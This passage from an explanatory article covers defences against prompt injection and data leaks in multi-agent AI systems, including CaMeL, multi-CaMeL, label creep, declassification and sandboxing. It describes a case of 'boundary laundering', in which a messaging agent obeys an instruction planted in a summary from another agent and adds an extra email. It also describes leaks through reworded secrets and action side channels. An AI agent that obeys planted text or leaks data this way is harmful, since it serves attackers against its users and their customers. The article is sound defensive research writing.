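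The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the extra email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because the data lost its untrusted label as it passed between agents.

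The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo extended to groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates differ little in this test, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. Multi-CaMeL completed less useful work, though the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. This suggests that planning without seeing the data depends partly on the model's skill, and that the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

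These experiments ran without any security policies, so they tested whether planted text could change what the agents did, not whether private data could leak through a permitted step. An operator who wants protection against both still has to write the policies.

### How labels spread

Combining data can only make labels stricter, so sensitive labels tend to spread through a long task, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures label creep as the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one, because a policy may block any of these calls.

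Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads a confidential customer record in the third. The record stays in its context, so all 18 calls from that point on (90%) carry the sensitive label. If a second agent instead reads the record, makes the two other calls that depend on it and passes nothing back, only three calls (15%) carry the label.

Gregory and colleagues simulated over 9,000 abstract tasks on teams of agents with different patterns of connections. Labels spread less when more agents could communicate directly, because agents that relay a message also pick up its label. Across nine patterns, the correlation between utility loss and the density of connections was −0.96. Larger teams also helped, but they can have many more connections to monitor. A fully connected team of five agents has 10 connections, and one of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents could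 also help.

None of these designs prevented label creep entirely. The simulation used no language models and counted every sensitive call as a loss, even though a real policy would allow many of them. So it is better evidence for comparing the designs than for estimating how much work a real company would lose.

The alternative is declassification, which means removing a label under a rule that defines when this is safe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for this among the unsolved problems, along with the extra running time that tracking often requires. Lampson's bill suggests one such rule, restricting the form of the answer. If the confidential part of an agent's reply can only be one of the next 30 dates, it carries less than 5 bits of information, however the agent chose it. A free-text summary of a confidential record could reveal almost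 anything in that record.

*APPA* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover when a label blocks a step, instead of abandoning the task. In tests on a security benchmark and on simulated office work, it kept between 64.2% and 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. The results are encouraging for office agents, but they hold only for the policies tested, and 64.2% utility would be a considerable loss for a company that relies on its agents.

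### Why arbitrary code weakens the guarantees

CaMeL can track data because its interpreter runs every step of the program itself. If a step passes the data to an ordinary shell command or a newly installed package, the interpreter can observe only the input and output. Any part of the input could have affected any part of the output, possibly in an encoded form. The command or package might also read other files, contact another server or save data to disk for a later step, without making a tool call that the interpreter could check.

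Language models cause a similar difficulty. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) explains that traditional tracking follows data through a computer's memory, whereas a model can reword a secret or let it influence a decision without copying any of it. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, looks for this influence in agents' behaviour, including what they store in memory and use in later sessions. On 400 test scenarios, it detected such flows considerably better than Fides, an earlier label-based system. NeuroTaint is an offline auditing tool, so it can help an operator discover a leak but isn't designed to block one as it happens.

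Even a program that stays inside the interpreter can leak information through which actions it takes. If it sends a reminder only to customers who owe money, anyone who sees that a reminder went out learns about the debt, whatever the reminder contains. This reveals a single bit, but a program that can do it thousands of times could reveal much more. Restricting the language the agent writes its programs in, and the number of outside actions they can take, keeps the leak manageable.

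A coding agent can't work under all these restrictions, because its job is to run new code. The operator can instead treat the whole sandbox as one tool. Each input has a label, and every output gets the strictest of the input labels, because the interpreter doesn't track which inputs affected which outputs. The sandbox must have no network connection or storage shared with other tasks, or data could leave without its label being checked.

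This arrangement is safe but blocks a lot of harmless output if the sandbox contains anything confidential. The shop can avoid most of this problem by giving its coding agent invented customer records for testing. The agent's code change then can't contain real customers' data. If the source code isn't secret either, this removes private data from Willison's lethal trifecta. The change is still untrusted, so a person has to review it before it runs on the live site. Some bugs appear only with real records, such as an address in an unexpected format, and a developer may have to reproduce these by hand.
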